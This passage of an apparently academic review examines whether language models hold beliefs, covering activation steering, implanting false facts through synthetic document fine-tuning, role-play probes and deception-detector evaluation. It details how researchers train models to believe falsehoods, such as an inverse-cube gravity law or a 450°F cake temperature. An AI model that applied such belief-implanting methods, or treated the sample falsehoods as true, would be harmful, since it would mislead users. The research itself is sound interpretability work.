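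A trial could count as a success even if the model's final answer stayed the same. It was enough, for example, for Paris's lead in score to fall from 4 to 3.8 after the intervention. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues compare their success rates with 50%, but this baseline may be too low. They always strengthened the answer the model had not chosen, so a success usually meant that the leading answer's lead shrank. Any disturbance that made the model less decisive would also shrink the lead, and could succeed more than half the time without carrying any information about New York.

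Their notion of belief is also weaker than the one Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria require. An activation can encode New York because the model believes New York is the capital of France or because the model is about to deny that it is. A better test would be to inject New York and then ask the model which side of the Atlantic the French capital is on. If the model had acquired the belief, it should answer that the capital is on the American side.

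### What else a steering vector might do

Steering experiments show that changing a model's activations changes its output. To infer that the model uses a belief, researchers also have to show that the change in activations was a change in belief.

The vector may simply make certain words more likely. In the retraction study, when Yang and Jia steered too strongly, Llama kept writing "nor" after the answer and Olmo wrote "Nope" or "notwithstanding", which suggests that the vector partly promotes words of negation. The tests with "is" and with the fine-tuned model make it unlikely that this explains the whole effect. A further control would be to add the vector where there is no answer to be wrong about, such as after a character's name in a story. If "nor" became more likely there too, the vector would represent more than a belief.

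This objection applies more strongly to Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues' vector, since it encodes the rival answer itself. But one of their results is hard to explain as a push towards a name. They showed models questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant one answer was, without explaining the labels, and asked for the label of a new question. Injecting the false answer into Gemma raised the share of 3s from 17% to 47% when the labels tracked the false answer, and lowered it from 35% to 23% when they tracked the true one. The same experiment showed no effect in Llama on the pronoun task.

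Kumaran and colleagues steered confidence in Gemma and found that the share of questions it declined to answer fell from 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest towards high confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from declining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the model's decision rule. But they derive "confidence in declining" from the probability that the model writes the number for that option, which is nearly the behaviour they wanted to explain. They also built the steering vector from differences in this quantity, so steering may have directly changed the probability of writing that number.

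The vector might instead encode hesitancy. A hesitant model would keep writing, check the birthplace and discover its mistake without first believing that the answer was wrong. Yang and Jia tested three measures of Llama's uncertainty, based on its token probabilities and on how much its answers varied over five attempts. None predicted retraction much better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.505 to 0.533. But these measures describe the model's outputs, so they don't establish what the vector contains. The retractions of correct answers are better evidence against hesitancy. Checking a correct answer should usually confirm it, but the steered model retracted 87% of its correct answers.

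Researchers could test this more directly by building a separate vector for hesitancy and comparing its effects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that separate whether an answer is correct from how confidently the model expresses it, which is a step toward such a test.

The vector could also disrupt the model's processing in general. In the retraction study, Yang and Jia took 188 maths problems that Llama had got wrong and steered the model near its first mistake. Steering towards "incorrect" led to the right final answer in 38% of cases. But steering towards "correct", which should have made the model stand by its mistake, still led to the right answer in 18%. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the disruption itself.

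To test whether steering has an effect only because it disrupts the model, one can steer by the same amount in a random direction. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this control for a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers. In Qwen2 7B, steering from one extreme to the other along this direction lowered the error rate by 9.1 percentage points, from 61% to 52%. Steering in a random direction lowered it by 0.8 points, and steering at right angles to the learned direction lowered it by 0.3. The effect is much smaller than in the retraction study, but there is better evidence that it depends on the direction.

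*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that steering effects grow in proportion to the vector's size until it becomes too large. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues kept the activation's length constant, but an injection can still change its direction a lot. If the original and injected activations were equally long and at right angles, adding twice the injected one would turn the original by 63 degrees. Real activations usually point in more similar directions than that, so the actual turn was probably smaller.

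The two main studies ran these controls:

| Control | Yang and Jia | Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | No, but compared two related directions | No |
| Size | Chose the smallest strength that worked | Kept the activation's length constant |
| Direct effect on the next word | Added "is" after the answer | Stopped injecting before the final answer |
| Unrelated task | No | No |
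| Removal | No | No |

The two related directions in the retraction study came from the birthplace questions, one separating retracted from unretracted answers and the other separating correct from incorrect ones. Both had large effects on those questions, raising Llama's retractions of wrong answers to 73% and 79%, but on the celebrity questions their effects were smaller than the belief direction's. This comparison shows that the belief direction generalizes well, but it doesn't test what steering equally strongly in an arbitrary direction would do.

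### Removing the direction

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) states that a direction that reliably controls a behaviour should produce the behaviour when researchers add it and suppress the behaviour when they ablate it. Steering in the opposite direction is no substitute for ablation, because it also moves the activation somewhere new. Harding's condition of use likewise requires removing the information. Cho and colleagues removed their correctness direction from five models, and probes then did no better than guessing. But they measured only the probes, so the result doesn't show whether the models' answers depended on the direction.

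A removal test in the retraction study could set every answer to the same position along the belief direction and then let the model continue. If the model normally relies on that direction, the probe's original readings should no longer predict which answers it retracts. If they still do, the model is probably using another record of the same judgement, perhaps at a different token or along a different direction. The steering results would then show that the model responds to steering along the belief direction, but not that it relies on that direction without steering.

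## False facts implanted by training

Further training can change what a model treats as true in every later conversation, whereas steering changes how it treats an answer only while researchers keep adding the vector. Researchers can therefore choose a falsehood, train a model to accept it, and check whether their methods for reading beliefs detect the change.

### Where truth and belief come apart

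A probe for truth and a probe for the model's beliefs give the same answers wherever the model is right. Suppose a model is right about 95 of 100 test statements. A perfect truth probe scores 100% and a perfect belief probe scores 95%, so the accuracy criterion favours the truth probe even though the goal is to measure belief. Herrmann and Levinstein apply the criterion only where the model should know the answer. But if researchers drop the five statements the model has wrong, both probes score 100% and the test can't tell them apart.

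A model's own mistakes could help separate what it believes from what is true, but researchers often can't tell whether the model believes a mistake or was guessing. When researchers implant a false claim through training, they know in advance what the model is supposed to believe. They can also apply the same probe to the same sentence before and after training.

| Statement | True? | Believed before training? | Believed after training? |
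|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes bake best at 350°F. | yes | yes | no |
| Cakes bake best at 450°F. | no | no | yes |

If the training works, a belief reader should reverse both verdicts, so its percentage correct on this pair should fall from 100 to 0. A truth reader shouldn't change either verdict.

### Documents from a world where the claim is true

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in the chat model Llama 3.3 70B. Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning, which works as follows:

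1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences. If gravity followed a different law, for example, the description might need to explain why a year is still the same length.
2. Have a language model list kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, then write and revise 40,000 of them, at about 500 tokens each.
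3. Put a short marker at the start of each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
4. Train the model to predict the text of the documents, as in pre-training.

The documents aren't conversations, so a model that later gives a user the false baking temperature isn't repeating a reply it was trained to give.

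The claims ranged from plausible to absurd:

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days. |
| Earlier event | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022. |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air, which seals its cracks. |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square. |

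The first kind, in which Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that a real event hadn't happened, is a weak test. The events they chose were surprising, so the model often favoured the false version before any training.

They compared this method with prompting and with editing the model's weights directly. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation, and used the most persuasive one. For editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights of one layer so that a subject leads to a new object, such as 450°F instead of 350°F. AlphaEdit suits single associations, so they had to break each description into many short edits. If an edit was too short, the model couldn't connect it with the others, and if it was too long, AlphaEdit altered the wrong representation.

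### Acting on the claim

The first measure of depth was generality, or whether the model used the claim in related tasks. For the claim about cakes, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false version of the claim or the true one.

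Prompting and document fine-tuning did well, though less so on egregious claims, while direct editing mostly failed. When a user wanted to improve a trading algorithm, the fine-tuned model recommended building it around "Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring", an invented tendency of traders to favour prices at certain ratios. The false law of gravity even affected estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

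When Slocum and colleagues trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of the same description instead of more varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but worse on these indirect ones. Repetition was apparently enough to make it state a claim, but the model needed more varied documents to reason from the claim. The reported rates leave out answers the judge found ambiguous, so they may overstate how often the claims affected the model's work.

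### Keeping the claim under challenge

The second measure was robustness. Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In other tests, they asked it to find the error in a text that stated the false claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four rounds. Fine-tuned models kept most of their false claims, except for some egregious ones, while prompted models often gave theirs up.

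One implanted claim was that Kansas voters had passed a 2022 referendum, by 52% to 48%, to remove abortion rights from the state constitution. Voters actually rejected the amendment. When told to answer from first principles, the fine-tuned model still gave the false result, while the prompted model gave the true one.

More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and let it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. It switched between the implanted claim and the true one while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. So the model could still retrieve the older information, and a probe might detect it even if the model no longer believed it.

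Giving up a claim doesn't show that the model never believed it. A prompted model has only one source for the claim, and a reasonable person who believed the claim would also drop it after learning that their only source might be wrong. Fine-tuned models also often abandoned their claims when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But the original model accepted falsehoods when the search returned a detailed false account, so this test may mostly measure how much a model trusts search results.

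### What the truth probes read

For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on 200 true and false statements that assigned things to categories, such as a statement that an airline is a company. They applied the probe to the implanted claims and the facts those claims replaced, and counted a success when it labelled the implanted claim true and the real fact false.

After either prompting or document fine-tuning, the probe switched from classifying most of the false claims that weren't egregious as false to classifying them as true. These classifications were inaccurate, but they are what a probe for belief should produce if the implanting had worked. When Slocum and colleagues told the models to scrutinise their beliefs, belief in the false claims, as measured by the probe, fell more in prompted models than in fine-tuned ones, and the models' answers showed the same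 difference.

The training documents also made "cake" and "450°F" a familiar pair, so a probe that detects familiar pairings would reverse its classifications too. Some evidence suggests that familiarity isn't enough to change a model's answers, since training on chats in which the model was told to pretend a claim was true didn't implant the claim. But this result concerns the model's answers, not the probe. Testing the probe on negated versions of the claims would be more informative.

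In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and tried to find a direction that would expose the implanted claims. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones by the same method and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 to separate real truths from all falsehoods, including implanted ones, and tested it on the remaining one. They included implanted true facts so that the probe could not simply detect which facts came from synthetic documents.

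This probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all the claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues conclude that a linear probe can't distinguish the missed claims from genuine knowledge. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a probe trained on other facts can miss a difference specific to one claim.

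The claims the probe flagged may still have been beliefs. Slocum and colleagues found that part of a similar probe's direction responded to hypothetical scenarios and part to whether something was normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected how the documents presented a claim rather than whether the model believed it.

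### Why egregious claims stayed brittle

The best predictor of success in implanting a false fact was the probability that the original model gave the false answer when choosing between it and the true one. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation on most tests. For the more plausible claims, 10,000 documents were usually enough to change answers to direct questions, while for egregious claims, adding more documents kept increasing the effect. When Slocum and colleagues added a warning to every document that its contents were false, belief weakened only in the egregious claims.

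Models could also accept an egregious claim in one setting and reject it in another. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when it had to criticise a text stating it.

A likely explanation is that many other facts a model has learned depend on basic facts. With an inverse-cube law, planets couldn't keep stable orbits, so anything the model has learned about the solar system can lead it back to the inverse-square law. Little else depends on whether a golfer accepted an offer. But the claims that conflict with the most knowledge were also the least probable to begin with, so their low initial probability could also explain these results. Researchers could separate the two explanations by implanting equally improbable claims that differ in how many other facts they contradict.

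### How the measures match the criteria

The three measures correspond roughly to three of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria:

| Measure of depth | Nearest criterion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Use | Whether the state the probe reads causes the behaviour |
| Robustness | Coherence | Whether the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1 |
| Resemblance to true statements | Uniformity | Whether the probe reads belief or familiarity |

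Robustness and coherence are the least closely matched pair. A debate tests whether the model can reconcile the claim with other things it accepts, but it also tests stability over time, which Herrmann and Levinstein left out of their standard. The probe test is relevant to uniformity because a probe trained on one kind of statement was applied to statements about baking, gravity and politics.

Accuracy has no counterpart here, because a successful result means decoding a falsehood. Slocum and colleagues in effect test whether the decoded claim is the one they trained the model to believe, rather than whether it is true. This solves the problem with false beliefs only if the training succeeded.

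### Facts supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for each claim. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever appeared in a marked field of its system prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand facts, most of them false, and put the relevant fact in the field before each document. They then tested the model with false facts it hadn't been trained on.

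Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that rely on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source in either the answer or the written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

The original model often followed the fact but attributed it to the prompt, so some of the gain comes from dropping the attribution. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, the share of answers that followed the fact rose from 0.30 to 0.57, and the share that followed it without citing the prompt rose from 0.08 to 0.32. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed the fact about 90% of the time after training, but did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases.

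Sutradhar and Roger then added a training stage that rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never citing the prompt. They warn that this makes the belief rate harder to trust, because the model may have learned to stop mentioning the field without believing the fact any more than before.

The effect was weaker when a user pushed back. In one test of 80 false claims, the user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted the claim. The original model maintained the false claim in 0.6% of conversations, the trained model in 47%, and the version with the extra rewards in 55%. Models fine-tuned on a single claim held to it more often, both in this test and on questions that assumed the truth.

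To look inside the models, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words an activation in the middle layers makes the model more likely to write. They counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" and "wrong", in English or Chinese. These are the averages just after the model had read the field:

| Model | Fact in the field | Words for falsity |
|---|---|---|
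| Original | false | 0.534 |
| Original | true | 0.007 |
| Fine-tuned on a single claim | that claim | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuned on a single claim | other false facts | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the field | false | 0.013 |
| Trained to believe the field | true | 0.010 |

The models fine-tuned on a single claim still registered other falsehoods, so the effect was largely specific to that claim. But their reading for those falsehoods was lower than the original model's, which may reflect a more general loss of scepticism. In a separate test, these models gave invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, an average probability of 34% of being real, compared with 0.8% for the original model.

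The result for the model trained to believe the field is harder to interpret. Sutradhar and Roger gave it some of Marks and Tegmark's simple false statements. Its reading was above 0.3 when the statements appeared in an ordinary system prompt and almost zero when they appeared in the field. The model may have believed whatever was in the field, or training may have taught it to suppress words for falsity there.

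### The circularity objection

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples in which a model says something it believes is false, so they need to know what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, had hoped to meet this need by implanting a known belief through synthetic document fine-tuning. They concluded that this doesn't avoid the problem, because checking whether the training worked takes essentially the same methods as finding out what any other model believes.

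To show that a truth probe detects belief, a researcher needs a falsehood that the model believes, and so implants one through training. Using the probe to confirm that the model believes it would assume what the experiment is meant to establish. The researcher can instead rely on the model's behaviour, but must then show that the behaviour is a good test of belief.

Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and then infer what it believes from its actions. With a language model, we are uncertain about both its beliefs and its aims. A model that sets an oven to 450°F may believe that cakes need that temperature, or it may be imitating its training documents.

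The content of a belief can also be hard to specify exactly. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who believes they left their keycard at home. There may be no further fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Likewise, it may be unclear whether a model trained on the cake documents believes that 450°F is best or only that professional bakers recommend it.

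Prompts raise the same difficulty. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. This did not happen when they told Gemini to pretend to be Qwen. They infer that the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, but their evidence is again Gemini's behaviour.

Despite this objection, researchers can establish that the documents changed the model's answers and activations, because they know which documents they used and can compare the model before and after training. It is still unclear whether this change amounts to a new belief.

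### Agreement among measures

The best reply is that several imperfect tests can support one another if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model is as likely as not to believe a claim. Each of three tests has a 90% chance of a positive result if it does and a 30% chance if it doesn't. If the tests are independent and all three are positive, the odds of belief are

(0.9/0.3)³ = 27 to 1

This is a probability of about 96%. But if all three tests respond to the familiarity of the claim, the second and third results add no evidence, and the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%.

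Slocum and colleagues' results give the reply some support. After document fine-tuning, all three measures were usually favourable for the more plausible claims and weaker for the egregious ones. With prompting, the generality tests and the standard probe were favourable, but the robustness tests were not.

Comparing the measures on individual claims in the same model is a more demanding check of whether they agree. Sutradhar and Roger compared the Jacobian lens reading for each of their 80 facts with how often the model maintained that fact under push-back. If the two agreed, the readings should have contained more words for falsity for facts the model never maintained than for facts it did. In the model without the extra rewards, the AUROC for this comparison was 0.47, so the reading did not help predict which facts the model would defend, possibly because nearly all the readings were close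 to zero. With the extra rewards, the AUROC was 0.79.

Agreement also can't completely remove the circularity. The 90% and 30% in the example are invented, and to measure the real figures, researchers would need models whose beliefs they already knew. They could still reduce the chance that the measures share a flaw by testing for a causal link between them. For example, they could take the model trained on the cake documents, steer its representation of the claim towards falsity, and see whether it sets the oven to 350°F again.

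## Role-play: what a model says in character and what it represents as true

A model prompted to play Aristotle will say that the Sun orbits the Earth, without any further training. An actor could say the same line without believing it, so it isn't obvious what a probe for belief should find. If the reading for "The Sun orbits the Earth" stays low, the probe may be tracking the model's own view rather than Aristotle's. If the reading rises, either the model's belief has changed or the probe is tracking what is appropriate to say. Sycophantic lying raised a similar problem, because the user may have persuaded the model.

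When models judge other speakers, they distinguish saying something from claiming it is true. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 models whether it makes sense for a speaker, Robin, to say "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." On average, the models accepted this 40 percentage points more often if Robin was reading the first part aloud from a worksheet. The gap was 53 points when the models reasoned in writing first. But the models may have been applying a learned rule about such sentences, and judging what a speaker says is different from speaking in character.

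### Old theories and old falsehoods

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed ("era-believed"), such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected ("era-false"). A probe that tracks only truth should score both kinds alike, whoever the model is playing, while one that tracks the character's opinions should score the era-believed statements higher.

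They brought out the characters in four ways:

- **System prompt:** a description of the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- **Biographical facts:** up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the character's name.
- **Fine-tuning:** training on 300 answers written in character.
- **Character training:** a longer procedure that trains the model on a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then on self-descriptions in character.

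The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen 3 8B served as a check. Llama answered questions about its identity in character every time with the system prompt and 98% of the time after fine-tuning, but only half the time when given 32 biographical facts.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained linear probes on 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's plain statements. They then put each new statement in a user's message and read the activation at its last token. Their main measure is

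protection gap = change in score for era-believed statements − change in score for era-false statements

Each change is the difference the character makes to the probe's raw score. At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was 0.86 with the system prompt and 0.93 after fine-tuning, and it was positive for all 15 characters. So the probe responded only slightly to the character. On a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 the average for true ones, the system prompt produced a gap of 0.033 in Qwen, and the gap was positive for nine characters.

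To test behaviour, they started the model's reply with one of the character's false claims and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama, along with the shift in the probe's reading on the 0-to-1 scale. The last row is for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples (here, bad medical advice) makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

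| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shifts are only roughly comparable. The emergent misalignment shift comes from statements that deny or praise historical atrocities. The character training shift is the difference between era-believed and era-false statements at layer 30. At layer 56, that difference is 0.20.

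For system prompts and ordinary fine-tuning, these results favour the view that the probe tracks something that playing a character leaves mostly unchanged. The model plays Darwin while still representing the aether as false. The fine-tuned models' behaviour also supports this view. They defended falsehoods believed in the character's era 14% of the time, but defended true statements accepted in that era 65% of the time. Darwin believed both, so he would have had no reason to treat them differently. The models also often retracted a falsehood while staying in character.

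At layer 56, character training also made truths that the character's era had rejected score as less true, by 0.15 relative to truths the era had accepted. After ordinary fine-tuning, this difference was only 0.04. If the probe tracked only what was appropriate to say, its scores should have shifted after both kinds of training, because both produced models that spoke in character. The larger shift after character training therefore looks more like a change in what the model represents as true.

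The results for emergently misaligned models are harder to interpret. These models defended false claims of every kind, including simple factual errors for which the probe's output had changed by only 0.01, so part of their high rate of defending false claims comes from a general tendency to stick to earlier answers.

Several of the supporting checks are also weak because they use layer 30. In Llama, the probe trained on plain text separated true from false statements well in a chat format at layer 56 (AUROC 0.92), but did no better than guessing at layers 24 to 30. In one of the layer 30 checks, the system prompt lowered the probe's score for every kind of statement, and most of all for plain truths, but it's hard to draw any conclusion about belief from that.

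The models represented what a character would endorse separately from what is true. A new probe was 95% accurate at distinguishing false statements that people in the character's era believed from false statements they did not, and its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). A low cosine is weak evidence by itself, but the truth probe also gave the two kinds of statement similar average scores (−1.10 and −0.97), well below the 0.41 average for statements true both then and now. Differences in wording may have helped the new probe, since a superseded theory may read differently from an invented falsehood.

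### One place for the value and another for the point of view

A model needs some internal mechanism to keep a character's opinion apart from the facts. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for this mechanism with prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

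Steele and colleagues searched for a small set of directions that control the colour in the answer. To test these directions, they copied an activation's position along them from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed to the first prompt's colour. Directions found using questions about Anna's belief also worked on questions about reality, and vice versa. The transferred effect was 95% as strong as the original in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B. They conclude that these models store both colours in a shared "value slot", which doesn't mark whether a colour is believed or real.

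A different set of directions, at the last token of the question, selects the point of view. Suppose another prompt is about Ben's belief that a hat is green. If researchers copy the selecting component from that prompt into "In fact the cup is", the model answers "blue", which is the colour Anna believes the cup to be, rather than Ben's green. This worked in every case. The components for belief and for reality are distinct, since using one in place of the other had at most 16% of the effect in the main tests.

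Steele and colleagues also ran the removal test that the retraction study lacked. When they ablated the selecting directions in OLMo, correct answers fell from 96% to 0% for questions about Anna's belief and from 100% to 2% for questions about reality. Ablating random directions made almost no difference.

The same slot also holds beliefs that the model has to infer. Suppose Anna saw Ben paint the cup blue but missed a later coat of red. Directions found using stated beliefs still largely control the model's answer about what color Anna thinks the cup is. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2026) had already described how a model goes back to what a character saw when a question requires it.

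These experiments used short, artificial prompts and models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The prompts also stated the real colour, whereas a model playing Darwin has to get the facts about light from its training. No one has shown that a model uses the same selecting directions when it plays a character as when it answers a question about one. *One Mechanism for Many Mental Spaces* (2026) gives some reason to expect this, because it reports that directions found using beliefs also control answers about counterfactuals and other departures from reality, such as the colour of a flower in a painting.

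### What a probe trained on plain statements reads

When the prompt was "The cup is", with no mention of Anna or reality, the models gave the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases. They presumably also read a plain statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" as being about reality. If so, in a training set of plain statements, what is true in reality always matches what is true from the selected point of view, and a probe could learn either property.

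In role-play, what is true can differ from what the character would say, and which of these a probe detects may depend on where researchers read the activation. Sturgeon and colleagues read it at the end of a statement, before the model had to answer as Darwin. A low reading there may mean only that the model had not yet selected Darwin's view. They got similar results when the statement was in the model's own reply, but the model was not answering a question in that case either. Lampinen and colleagues read activations on supplied answers to questions, and their original probe reversed its ranking on "opposite day". The difference in results fits this explanation, though the two studies also used different models and prompts.

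Reading at an earlier token also has a risk, because a truth probe could learn to discount Anna's opinion by using information that the model doesn't use at that point. In one Qwen model, Steele and colleagues trained a probe on the colour words, and it always distinguished colours in the clause about Anna's belief from colours in the clause about reality. The directions that controlled the model's answer did not carry this distinction.

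A better test would be to ask a model playing Darwin whether light needs a medium, read the probe at the end of the question, and then ablate the directions that select Darwin's view. If the model switched to the modern answer, that answer would have been available throughout. If it still said that light needs the aether, the case for a changed belief would be stronger.

### Whose belief is it?

A reading that stays the same across characters is a success only if the belief belongs to something that doesn't change with the character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Anthropic, 2026) describes even an ordinary chatbot as a simulated character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine the chatbot's behaviour. If so, the reading that Sturgeon and colleagues took without a historical character may reflect the Assistant's view rather than that of a model playing no character.

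Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several candidates for what has the beliefs. One is the trained network, the abstract function defined by its design and weights. They report David Chalmers's objections that this function is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation, and varies too much in its behaviour between contexts. The hardware is no better a candidate, because machines in New York, Texas and California may each handle part of one conversation, and one machine may handle many conversations at once.

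Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to what he calls a thread, a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation. He ascribes "quasi-beliefs" to it, meaning that its behaviour can be interpreted as showing beliefs, whether or not it really has any. A thread can survive a change of model, such as when a service answers one message with a fast model and the next with a slower one.

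Beckmann and Butlin prefer to count one entity for each model that takes part in a conversation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much more. When Llama 3 70B predicts a token after 100 earlier ones, each of its 80 layers has 8 sets of stored vectors. This gives 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. A new model that took over the conversation would receive only the transcript. But the original model could recompute all those numbers from the transcript, so their quantity doesn't establish a connection beyond the two that Birch allows.

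They also take seriously the idea that the believer is a persona, either within one conversation or wherever the model adopts it.

Uniformity across contexts requires one decoding method that keeps working when the prompt or persona changes, but not necessarily one verdict. Whether the verdict should change depends on whose belief it is:

| Whose belief | Is there an aether, when the model plays Darwin? | What uniformity across contexts demands |
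|---|---|---|
| The trained network | no | one method, with the same verdict under every prompt |
| One model in one conversation | no, unless the conversation has changed its mind | one method, though verdicts may differ between conversations |
| A thread | the same | a method that still works after a change of model |
| Darwin in one conversation | yes | a method that reads his view throughout that conversation |
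| Darwin wherever the model plays him | yes | one method, with the same verdict each time he appears |

If the believer is the trained network, only the system prompt and the biographical facts test whether its beliefs are uniform across contexts, because they don't change the weights. Fine-tuning produces a different network, which could have different beliefs without any failure of uniformity. The small effect of the system prompt is therefore the most relevant result for the trained network as a candidate believer, and it is fairly favourable.

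More can change within a single conversation, so a researcher would have to separate beliefs that changed because of evidence or reasoning from verdicts that only follow the assigned character.

Uniformity is much harder to meet for threads that span more than one model. Two models' activations can have different numbers of dimensions, and the same direction need not mean the same thing in both. A linear probe trained on one model therefore can't simply be applied to the other, and Herrmann and Levinstein would count two separate probes as two schemes. A belief could therefore belong to a thread and still fail Herrmann and Levinstein's standard. This isn't an objection to Chalmers, since he ascribes quasi-beliefs from behaviour.

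To read a persona's beliefs, researchers would need something closer to the probe for what a character would endorse. When the model plays someone from before germ theory, the probe would have to output "yes" for the aether and "no" for germ theory. If the character is Darwin, researchers would have to judge the probe's accuracy by Darwin's opinions rather than by the facts. Steering along the probe's direction would also have to change what the character says, which Sturgeon and colleagues didn't test.

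## Belief inferred from behaviour alone

Implanted facts and role-play are hard to interpret partly because researchers have to decide whether a model's behaviour or its activations are the better guide to what it believes. Decision theorists have proved that if someone's preferences among options are orderly enough, we can work out both their credences and their desires from those preferences. But in 2024 it wasn't clear that language models had preferences, and the models showed little behaviour from which to infer any, so Herrmann and Levinstein started with the activations.

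Language models now do much more than they once did. Friedman and Duede point to agents that use search engines and send emails. Frontier models have also played whole games of Werewolf against each other, in which players with hidden roles have to work out who is lying and persuade the others how to vote.

It's still hard to know what a model wants. Goldstein and Levinstein find that models' behaviour in games is suggestive but not decisive evidence of the plans that go with beliefs and desires. To infer beliefs from behaviour, researchers need a method that works without knowing the model's aims, or one that fixes those aims in the prompt.

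### Do stated probabilities explain decisions?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues developed a method of the first kind in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (February 2026) and present it as a way to apply the use criterion. They ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease, then describe the same patient in a new conversation and ask for a diagnosis. They keep the conversations separate because people who have just stated a probability may adjust their next decision to fit it.

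They then check whether a roughly rational decision-maker who really held the stated probabilities could have made the same decisions. Such a decision-maker picks the probability q_a of taking each action a so as to maximise

Σ q_a U_a − C(q)

Here U_a is the expected utility of action a, given the decision-maker's beliefs, and C(q) is a penalty that makes its choices partly random. One choice of C gives the softmax function. The utilities can be anything, as long as they depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. If they could also depend on other details of the case, we could explain any decisions by supposing that the model's utilities favoured exactly those decisions.

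Two conditions follow. The first, sufficiency, is that once we know the stated probability, the decision should add no information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states a probability of 30% for each of 100 patients and diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60, the stated probability is right on average. But the risk is 50% among the patients it diagnosed and about 17% among the others, so the model used information that its stated probability left out.

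A model that gave random probabilities and random diagnoses would also meet this condition, so Yamin and colleagues add monotonicity. As the stated probability p rises, decisions should shift towards actions that are worth relatively more when the patient is ill. If d_a is the utility of an action when the patient is ill minus its utility when the patient is healthy, then

Σ q_a(p) d_a

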